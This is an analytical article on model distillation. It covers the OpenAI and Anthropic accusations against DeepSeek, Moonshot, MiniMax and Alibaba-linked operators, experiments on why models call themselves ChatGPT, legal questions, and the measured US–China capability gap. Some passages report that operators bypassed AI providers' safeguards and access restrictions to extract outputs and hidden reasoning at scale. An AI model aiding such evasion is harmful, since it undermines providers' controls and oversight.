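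reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Suppose a student writes "7 × 8 = 54" in the middle of a long solution. If the student gave "54" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the reward for that token is about −6. Where the two models agree, the reward is near zero. The student therefore learns where it went wrong, while a checkable reward would show only that the final answer was wrong.

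An outsider who sees only text can't calculate this reward. It requires the teacher's probability for each token the student writes, given the student's solution up to that point, and chatbot replies don't include these probabilities. The student and teacher also need to divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "809" as a single token and the other as "80" and "9", their probabilities don't match up directly. *When to Follow the Teacher* (October 2026) lists a shared vocabulary and access to these probabilities as assumptions. An outsider can still ask a chatbot to correct or grade the student's work, but the reply carries far less information than a probability for every token.

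On-policy distillation has limits even for developers who can run the teacher themselves. Like other forms of imitation, it doesn't train the student to surpass the teacher. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the teacher may also give high probability to a plausible wrong solution, or low probability to a correct one that takes an unfamiliar route. Its method uses a checkable reward to decide when the student should follow the teacher's probabilities. With answers limited to about 1,000 tokens, students trained this way scored 2.9 points higher than students that always followed the teacher.

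## OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

R1 was the teacher in many of the experiments above, but OpenAI believes that R1 itself learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning. There is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek employees collected OpenAI's outputs, though nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. The evidence that R1 trained on those outputs is much weaker, and nobody has published a measurement of how much they improved R1.

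### The dispute from January 2025 to February 2026

DeepSeek was suspected of training on OpenAI's outputs even before it released R1. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that V3, the DeepSeek model behind R1, sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Within days of R1's release on January 20, 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that it had, according to the Taipei Times. Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details.

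OpenAI was less specific at the time. A spokesperson told Fortune that companies based in China and others were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading U.S. AI companies". Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation and trying to find out who was behind them.

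In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee had met with US AI companies and received a letter from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its models. It also accused the employees of using its models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data.

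OpenAI sent the committee another memo on February 12, 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US developers. OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions while hiding where their requests came from. It also said the employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

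John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, spoke as if it were settled that R1 had been trained on OpenAI's outputs. He said Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". But according to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI's accusation in the memo was that DeepSeek had collected outputs to train R1's successor. Any outputs that employees collected after R1's release in January 2025 can't have helped train R1.

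### What OpenAI could observe

OpenAI can see which accounts use its models and what they ask for, but it can't see what customers do with the answers.

| Claim | OpenAI's evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek had access | Accounts that OpenAI links to DeepSeek employees | How OpenAI made the link |
| DeepSeek collected outputs | Code that requested outputs automatically | How many, from which models and when |
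| DeepSeek trained on them | Similar reasoning and phrasing in R1 | Whether any of the outputs entered R1's training data |
| R1 gained from them | No published measurement | How well R1 would have done without them |

Developers also collect a rival's outputs for reasons other than training. DeepSeek openly tested GPT-4o against R1, and one of its AIME tests used 64 answers per problem, or 1,920 for the 30 problems. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper also reports results on ArenaHard, a test in which GPT-4 judges pairs of answers, so DeepSeek had an ordinary reason to have an OpenAI model grade R1's answers.

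The content and number of the requests could show whether DeepSeek was testing or training. Hundreds of thousands of requests for worked solutions to new problems would be hard to explain as testing. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported such figures from the memo. In its own accusations that month, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies. Toner considers Anthropic's account the most detailed from a US company.

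The resemblance between R1 and OpenAI's models is also hard for outsiders to judge. OpenAI hid the full reasoning traces of o1, its first reasoning model, from customers, so only OpenAI can compare them with R1's. If the traces are very similar, DeepSeek employees may have extracted some of o1's, or reinforcement learning may have led both models to similar habits.

One way to separate these explanations is to look at R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek says it trained by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of reasoning. During training, R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. If OpenAI found that R1-Zero's traces resembled o1's as closely as R1's do, copying would be a less likely explanation. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but DeepSeek deliberately made R1 write "I" more often because it believed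 users would find this more natural.

OpenAI could run a stronger test, because anyone can download R1's weights. It could take the answers it sent to the suspected accounts, along with similar answers that it never sent to anyone, and calculate the probability R1 assigns to each answer. If the probabilities were consistently higher for the first set, DeepSeek had probably trained R1 on those answers. The test could miss answers that appeared only once in R1's training data or that DeepSeek rewrote before training, but a clear positive result would be much better evidence than a similar style.

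### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek answered the accusation most fully during peer review of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, which *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages and would have taken in any AI-written text there.

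In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek wrote that it pretrained the base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's text in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

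V3-Base could have learned from a large number of OpenAI's answers by this indirect route, without anyone at DeepSeek requesting them. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek hasn't published what share came from OpenAI's models, but if, hypothetically, one token in a thousand did, that would be 14.8 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as in the largest Berkeley dataset. The effect would differ from that of fine-tuning, because those tokens would have been mixed with a thousand times as much other text.

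DeepSeek says it used its own models in the later stages for the same jobs that OpenAI says DeepSeek employees did with OpenAI's models. An older model, V2.5, wrote programs that generated tests for coding problems. V3 rewrote early reasoning traces, checked some answers against reference solutions and judged which of two answers was better. It judged each of 66,000 pairs four times, for a total of at least 264,000 judgments.

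The two accounts conflict if OpenAI's claim about grading and filtering refers to R1's training data, but not if the employees used OpenAI's models for other projects, benchmarks or experiments that DeepSeek abandoned.

Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's account because the company hasn't published the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* describes a critical review of the *Nature* paper that objects to this lack of openness and says the work is hard to reproduce. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes a general disclosure by DeepSeek that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under contract. The disclosure is consistent with the statement about V3-Base, which covers only that model's pretraining, but a supplier could sell text from OpenAI's models without telling the buyer.

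Some critics have claimed more than DeepSeek's paper supports. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee that the paper describes how DeepSeek improved R1 with external data. His *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) also cites the paper for an estimate that DeepSeek's first campaign produced a few thousand samples. The paper does describe a few thousand reasoning examples, but it reports that R1-Zero generated them and that V3 and human annotators edited them.

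### Why a model might call itself ChatGPT

Mahmood attributes V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT to the large scale of distillation, but V3 could have picked up the name from the web.

In the 2026 post *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Zhong examined this with OLMo 3, a model whose pretraining text is public. The text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. When Zhong asked the 32-billion-parameter base model who it was, it identified itself as GPT in 25.6% of its answers. After fine-tuning on human-written answers, which included nothing from OpenAI, it did so in 45.5%.

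Zhong then fine-tuned the same base model on other models' answers to the same thousand or so everyday requests, after removing examples that named an AI model or company. Each resulting model answered each of 22 questions about its identity eight times.

| Who wrote the fine-tuning answers | Student identifies as GPT | Student identifies as Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
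| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 54.0% |

The students took on their teachers' identities even though no example contained the teachers' names. Zhong attributes this to the many chatbot conversations in a base model's web training data, from which it learns to associate each chatbot's style with its name. Training on Claude's style therefore makes the name "Claude" more likely. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on this base model, perhaps because their styles were less familiar to it.

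To test the explanation, Zhong had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in the broken English of a cartoon caveman. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of three student models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from 66 percentage points to 28, so that model seems to have responded to content as well as style. In a follow-up experiment, other researchers had teacher models imitate each other's writing. The students picked up some of the imitated style, but they still tended to identify themselves as the model that had written the answers.

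OLMo's percentages give a rough idea of how much a model's claim to be ChatGPT should count as evidence. Suppose OLMo is equally likely to have trained on GPT-4o's answers or on people's answers, and it says once that it is GPT. The odds in favor of GPT-4o become

70.5 / 45.5 = 1.5 to 1

so the probability rises only from 50% to 61%. The same calculation for a model that calls itself Claude gives 52.8 / 2.8, or 19 to 1, which raises the probability to 95%. Calling itself ChatGPT is weak evidence because OLMo often did so anyway.

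These odds don't apply directly to DeepSeek's V3, which had different pretraining data and further training in how to describe itself. Zhong tested a later model, V3.1, which was one of the two instruction-tuned models whose claimed identities changed most. But this may only mean DeepSeek had trained it less thoroughly to give its own name. Zhong also did only one training run for each combination, and was unsure whether the results were evidence of distillation at all.

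The experiments show that either OpenAI's outputs or web text could have led V3 to call itself ChatGPT, but they can't show which of these happened. The name a model gives itself also doesn't show what else it learned. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, yet it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject. Zhong notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes misidentifies itself too, saying it is DeepSeek when users ask in Chinese.

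### What OpenAI's outputs could have added to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. Customers saw its final answers and a summary of its reasoning, but not the full traces, so DeepSeek couldn't just buy them, as Muennighoff and colleagues later did with Gemini's. OpenAI's letter of April 2025 suggests that DeepSeek employees obtained some of the hidden reasoning, but doesn't show how much. The summaries could also have been useful as preparation for reinforcement learning, as summaries were for the small models that Javaheri and colleagues tested.

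R1's training had several stages, and OpenAI's outputs could have contributed more to some than to others.

| Stage | What DeepSeek says it used | What OpenAI's outputs could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of V3-Base | Web pages and e-books | Ordinary chatbot answers found on the web |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | Problems with checkable answers | Some problems and reference answers |
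| First fine-tuning of R1 | Thousands of edited R1-Zero traces | Summaries, or full traces if employees obtained them |
| Second fine-tuning of R1 | About 600,000 reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1, and 200,000 others | Examples of writing, translation and general answers |
| Final reinforcement learning | Checkable rewards, and reward models for general requests | Judgments about which answers are better |

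R1-Zero is the most important evidence in DeepSeek's favor. In each of its 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI's outputs could not have replaced this practice, because the model had to make the attempts itself and a program could check them against known answers.

DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base rather than continuing to train R1-Zero, and it used R1-Zero's traces early in the new model's training.

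| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 | +1.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 97.3 | +1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.5 | −4.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 | +15.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 | +36.7 |
| ArenaHard (chat, with GPT-4 as judge) | 53.6 | 92.3 | +38.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 53.3 | +41.1 |

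R1 scored 64.2 points higher on AIME than V3-Base did at the start of R1-Zero's training. R1-Zero had gained 62.3 of those points, or 97%. If DeepSeek described its training accurately, the company could have reached nearly the same level in contest mathematics without any reasoning traces from OpenAI.

OpenAI's outputs could have made more difference to how R1 follows instructions and talks to users. Much of the improvement on ArenaHard, a test that GPT-4 judges, came in the final stage of training, which raised the score from 75.6 to 92.3. If DeepSeek had used GPT-4's judgments as rewards in that stage, R1 would probably have done especially well on the test. DeepSeek says the judgments came from V3. The score isn't enough to tell which account is right, because training on any good judge's preferences might raise it.

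The first fine-tuning also seems to have improved instruction following more than reasoning. The resulting version of R1 scored 71.7 on IF-Eval, well above R1-Zero, but only 59.0 on AIME. Reinforcement learning then brought the AIME score back up to 74.0. DeepSeek could have used o1 traces in that first fine-tuning, and the s1 experiment shows that even a thousand good traces can make a large difference, but DeepSeek could already generate them with R1-Zero.

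The biggest uncertainty is what V3-Base learned from AI-written web pages during pretraining. DeepSeek wrote that the pretraining data contained a significant amount of reasoning, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. Such training depends on early successes. A model that solves a problem in 15.6% of attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16, compared with 15% for a model that solves it in 1% of attempts. Web text written by OpenAI's models may have raised V3-Base's initial success rate, but nobody outside DeepSeek can tell by how much.

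V3-Base's weights are public, so another developer could repeat the reinforcement learning and check whether it produces a model like R1-Zero. That would test DeepSeek's claim that the method works without a teacher's traces. Someone would have to pretrain the model again without the AI-written pages to find out how much they contributed. Calculating the gap recovered would also require R1's scores with and without any outputs that DeepSeek employees collected, and neither company has published that comparison.

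An analysis on Just Security, a law and policy website, goes further and treats the disclosures of February 2026 as proof that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". The disclosures are good evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs, but they don't show how much the companies gained from them. Toner also sees strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but thinks several other causes of their progress are at least as important.

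### Terms of service, copyright and rulings

OpenAI's clearest legal argument is breach of contract. Its terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and separately forbid automated data extraction. OpenAI does allow some distillation, and Engadget notes that businesses can train smaller models on its outputs through its own platform. In its February 2026 memo, OpenAI acknowledged such legitimate uses but ruled out "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

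The House committee called the distillation "unlawful", but the violation it identified was a breach of US companies' terms of service, which is normally a civil matter rather than a crime. OpenAI might be able to win a claim over the automated collection of its outputs without proving that DeepSeek trained on them. To recover substantial damages, it would probably have to show what DeepSeek gained or what OpenAI lost, and there is little public evidence of either.

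Copyright offers OpenAI less protection, partly because the company's terms give customers whatever rights it has in the outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court also held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. That case concerned a computer-generated picture, but the same rule would make it hard to claim copyright in an answer that a chatbot wrote on its own.

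Toner suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The argument would probably be stronger for o1's hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers, which OpenAI sells to any customer who accepts its terms. So it matters legally as well as technically whether DeepSeek employees obtained full reasoning traces or only answers and summaries.

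In a June report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed defining "adversarial distillation" as large-scale extraction through unauthorized access to develop models for a foreign adversary or organizations under its jurisdiction (CNAS, 2026). Unauthorized access includes access that breaks a provider's contract terms. The definition would not cover a US company that used the same training method with permission.

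In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns, ASIS International reports. China's Ministry of Commerce has responded to US accusations against another company, Moonshot AI, over its model Kimi K3. It argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

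No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek. A lawsuit could require OpenAI to produce its records of the suspected accounts and DeepSeek to produce its training data, though a US court might have trouble obtaining records that DeepSeek keeps in China.

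## The wider claims of 2026 and the measured gap between US and Chinese models

In 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused operators linked to four Chinese developers of collecting Claude's outputs in about 45 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its reply. That is plenty of text for fine-tuning, but the number doesn't measure how much the developers gained from it. In May 2024 Chinese models were already within 3 points of the best US model on an index that combines many benchmarks. In July 2026 they were about 5 points behind.

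### What Anthropic says the developers collected

Anthropic published its first counts in February 2026, the same month as OpenAI's memo. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of such attacks. In a June 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. According to Euronext, Anthropic said the operators' campaign took place between April 22 and June 5.

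| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba-linked operators | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning, long tasks |

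In agentic work, a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* also lists software engineering and agentic reasoning as the targets of the Alibaba-linked campaign.

These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and only Anthropic has the full records. It says that technical data from the requests tie each of the February campaigns to a particular company. The counts are minimums and cover different periods, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. (SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a US think tank, and it published the report in October 2026.)

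DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax don't appear to have replied publicly to the February accusation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter.

DeepSeek's count of 150,000 exchanges is by far the smallest, but the requests were well chosen if Anthropic describes them correctly. In some, Claude was asked to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A student model can learn from such reasoning, as Orca did from GPT-4's explanations, even though it isn't a record of how Claude reached the answer. In others, Claude graded answers, and those grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says its own V3 made at least 264,000 such judgments for R1, so 150,000 exchanges could provide a good part of the grading for a similar project.

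Anthropic also says that developers use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A student model trained on these tasks practises on Claude's problems without copying its answers. The number of exchanges doesn't show how many produced answers, grades or new tasks.

They do seem to have valued the newest teacher model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

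### How much text this could be

Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges. If each had between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would contain

150,000 × 1,000 = 0.15 billion tokens

150,000 × 10,000 = 1.5 billion tokens

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so this would be 0.001% to 0.01% as much text. The table repeats the calculation for the other developers, again using V3's pretraining total, and also compares the totals with the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its six student models.

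| Developer | Tokens, in billions | Share of V3's pretraining text | Multiple of the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15–1.5 | 0.001%–0.01% | 0.03–0.35 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4–34 | 0.02%–0.2% | 0.8–8 |
| MiniMax | 13–130 | 0.09%–0.9% | 3–30 |
| Alibaba-linked operators | 28.8–288 | 0.2%–2% | 7–67 |

Even the smallest total is a sizeable fine-tuning set. At 0.15 billion tokens, it would match the largest dataset in the Berkeley experiments, and it has 150 times as many examples as the s1 team used. The largest total, 288 billion tokens, would be big enough to pretrain a small model. It is 72% of the roughly 400 billion tokens of synthetic text that Microsoft used to build phi-4.

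The higher figures probably overstate the amount of useful text, because a coding agent makes a new request at every step and each request usually repeats the conversation so far. If an agent needs 40 exchanges to fix one bug, 28.8 million exchanges would cover 720,000 tasks, slightly fewer than the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its student models. That is still many worked examples of a kind that developers can't easily find on the web.

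### Distillation in Chinese papers and patents

Anthropic's evidence comes from the teacher's side, but Reuters looked at the students' side in November 2026, reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. According to the Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies had written software to automate it and hired specialists to prepare the training material.

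Some researchers described their use of US models openly:

- In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and made 10,750 examples in two languages. It used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.
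- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for AI agents working together on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such work.

These examples prove that Chinese developers trained on US models' outputs, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's records can't prove. But the examples involve narrow tasks or small amounts of data, and most of the student models were small. They don't show that the outputs closed much of the gap between the two countries' best models. The Shanghai team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for stronger companies' breakthroughs.

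A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then reuse it for training as often as they like.

### How the Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor way to follow the gap over several years, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

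expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch estimates all of these together from the scores that models actually got. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a = 0.15, and one model is at 157 and another at 162. They would score 74% and 86% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, but 98% and 99% on one with a difficulty of 130. The same 5-point difference produces a gap of about 12 percentage points on the harder benchmark and only about 1 on the easier one, so a list of near-equal benchmark scores can make a follower look closer than it is.

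Five points is a substantial difference. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

The index has the weaknesses of the benchmarks behind it. Developers can tune their models for well-known tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so the real gap may be larger than the index shows.

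### The gap from September 2023 to August 2026

The scores below are from Epoch AI's data, which run to early August 2026. Each row compares the highest-scoring US and Chinese models released by that date.

| Date | US model | Score | Chinese model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 6, 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | Baichuan2-13B | 102.6 | 23.6 |
| September 24, 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | Qwen-14B | 112.6 | 13.6 |
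| May 7, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | DeepSeek-V2 | 124.6 | 3.0 |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | Qwen2-72B | 125.3 | 11.3 |
| January 20, 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 3.0 |
| July 25, 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.8 | 2.7 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 7.0 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 10.7 |
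| July 16, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |

SCSP gives a simpler history, estimated by eye from Epoch AI's chart, with a gap of about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Epoch also recalculates every score as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking were 9 points apart in its December 2025 data and 7 apart in the newer data.

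The choice of dates matters more than these revisions. In September 2023 the gap shrank by 10 points in less than three weeks, because Alibaba released Qwen-14B. A history that starts early that month and ends with R1 therefore shows dramatic convergence, but most of it had happened by May 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model. US models then pulled ahead with o1-mini, and R1 brought the gap back to where it had been eight months earlier.

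The early convergence also reflects slow progress by the leading US models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the best US score rose by only 1.4 points, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, so Chinese developers had more than a year to catch up with a score that barely changed.

Since January 2025, the best Chinese score has risen by 17.6 points, from R1 to Kimi K3, and the best US score has risen by 19.8. The 5.2-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is uncertain, because Epoch gives each model a range of several points. If the errors for the two models are independent, the true difference could be from about 1 to 9 points.

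### Measuring the gap in months

The gap looks different when measured in time. DeepSeek-V2 was only 3 points behind in May 2024, but it scored slightly lower than GPT-4 had nearly 14 months earlier. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind, but the first US model to reach its level, GPT-5.4 Pro, had done so only 4.4 months earlier. A follower can be further behind in points but closer in time because the leading models' scores have risen much faster since the first reasoning models, by about 14 points a year.

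Companies release models at intervals, so the measured delay depends on which US model one chooses for comparison. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three methods: comparing the follower with the US model that scores just above it, comparing it with the one just below, or fitting smooth lines to both countries' scores. For Kimi K3, the delay is 4.4 months using the model above and 5.3 using the model below, GPT-5.3 Codex. Dividing 5.2 points by 14 points a year also gives about 4.4 months. The choice matters more for R1, where the delay is one month using the model above and more than four using the model below.

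Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of 7 months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In a separate comparison of open and closed models in the first months of 2026, it found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed by an average of 4 months and 8 points.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the company's 2.8-trillion-parameter model still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance.

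The gap between Kimi K3 and US models varies widely by subject. In a test where people compare web pages and other interfaces built by two models, Kimi K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631, The Decoder reports. If these scores work like Elo ratings, people would prefer Kimi K3's work about 57% of the time. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, Kimi K3 solved about 39%, while some US models solved close to 90%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study of cyberattack skills, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

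Vicuna's scores followed a similar pattern in 2023. The pattern is consistent with distillation, since Anthropic says Moonshot asked Claude mainly for coding and agentic work, but it would also be consistent with a company focusing on the coding skills its customers pay for.

The gap between US and Chinese models looks smallest when measured by human preferences. Fortune (2026) reported that Stanford's latest AI Index found that the gap between the two countries' top chatbots had nearly closed in Arena scores, which are based on users' votes.

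Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points and fourth place. By December 4 it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also cites another index that puts it 93 days behind a US model.

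Artificial Analysis uses different tests and a different scale from Epoch's, so the gap of 11 to 12 points doesn't mean that Moonshot fell further behind after July. But the US had a clear lead in December 2026, and estimates still put it at around three to five months.

### Distillation or engineering

US officials and companies attribute much of China's progress to distillation. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese laboratories' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed.

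Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, according to AsiaOne, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, perhaps the only neutral party in the dispute, holds a view closer to theirs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that, in its view, distillation undermines. People close to the Chinese developers have an obvious reason to credit the developers' engineers.

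Moonshot's account of Kimi K3 supports the engineering explanation. The model has 896 specialized parts, called experts, and activates only about 16 at a time. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* summarizes Moonshot's estimate that the new design gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as Kimi K2 did. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the same base and used far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Neither description rules out distillation, because the reinforcement learning could have used tasks or grades from Claude.

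Computing power gives some evidence for both explanations. Epoch estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Qwen3-235B, and that OpenAI used about 14 times as many for GPT-5. The Qwen model came within about 5 points of GPT-5, which might suggest that it was trained on a rival's outputs. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took almost the same computing power as the Qwen model and scored 140.7, well above GPT-4, which had taken four times as much. Better methods had clearly made training far more efficient in both countries. The Qwen model still scored 4 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, and that difference could come from better engineering, a rival's outputs or its larger size.

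In February 2026, when Anthropic made its first accusations, the companies that had taken the most outputs from Claude did not have the best models. This suggests that Claude's outputs may not explain most of the progress.

| Developer | Best model at the time | Epoch score | Exchanges alleged that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 147.2 | None |
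| MiniMax | M2.5 | 146.8 | 13 million |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 146.5 | 150,000 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 146.2 | None |

All five score within 2 points of one another, although MiniMax allegedly made 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek. This counts against the idea that more exchanges with Claude reliably produce a better model, but the exchanges may still have helped. MiniMax might have been much weaker without Claude, and Z.ai and Alibaba could have learned from OpenAI's models or from other Chinese companies' published ones.

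Anthropic gave dates for the Alibaba-linked campaign, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Alibaba's best score rose by 7.1 points between April 20 and August 2, from Qwen 3.6 Max to Qwen 3.8 Max. Over nearly the same period, Moonshot's rose by 6.3 points and DeepSeek's by 5.1. Alibaba's extra gain of 1 or 2 points is within the margin of error. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have distilled US models in those months, which weakens the comparison. US officials have accused Moonshot of doing so for Kimi K3.

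### Why the index can't settle it

The index measures finished models, while the gap recovered depends on how good the same model would have been without the teacher's outputs. Suppose Kimi K3 would have scored 155 without them. Then distillation closed

(157.3 − 155) / (162.5 − 155) = 31%

of the gap to Fable 5. If it would have scored 150, distillation closed

(157.3 − 150) / (162.5 − 150) = 58%

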